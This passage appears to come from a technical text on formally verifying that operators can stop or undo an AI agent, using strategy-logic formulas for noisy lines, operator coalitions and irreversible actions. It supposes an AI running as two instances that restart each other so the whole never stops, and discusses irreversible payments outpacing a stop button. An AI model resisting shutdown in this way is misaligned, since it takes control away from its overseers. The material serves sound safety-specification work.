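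If the line is noisy, even a relay does not satisfy the formula. The engineer can either add the line to the coalition or, in the notation of Kurpiewski and colleagues, require AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩^(≥0.99) F stopped. Either way, the specification includes a dependence on the line that is missing from the policy definition.

The definition also uses the plural "operators". If two operators must act together, the formula is ⟨⟨operator 1, operator 2⟩⟩F stopped. If either may stop the agent alone, it is ⟨⟨operator 1⟩⟩F stopped ∧ ⟨⟨operator 2⟩⟩F stopped, which is stronger. Requiring both operators protects against a mistaken or malicious shutdown, while allowing either to act alone keeps shutdown possible when the other is asleep.

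Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an intervention plan has to settle who can authorise a stop and also what needs to stop, since switching off one component may leave the wider process running. The proposition "stopped" hides this second question. Suppose an AI runs as two instances, the operator can switch off one at a time, and whichever instance is still running can restart the other before the operator's next move. Then

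⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped₁ ∧ ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped₂

is true, because the operator can switch off either instance. But ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F(stopped₁ ∧ stopped₂) is false, because the two are never off together. An engineer who labels a state "stopped" when only the first instance is off would prove that the operator can stop the AI while the AI as a whole keeps running.

Undoing the agent's actions is harder to guarantee than stopping it. If "restored" labels the states in which the operator has reversed the agent's effects, the requirement would be AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F restored. This formula is false for any agent that can take an irreversible action, such as sending a payment that nobody can recall. Developers can take such actions away from the agent, require a person to carry them out, or limit their probability, as Baheri and Wei do. A stop button cannot replace these measures, because the operator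 might not press it until after the payment has gone through.
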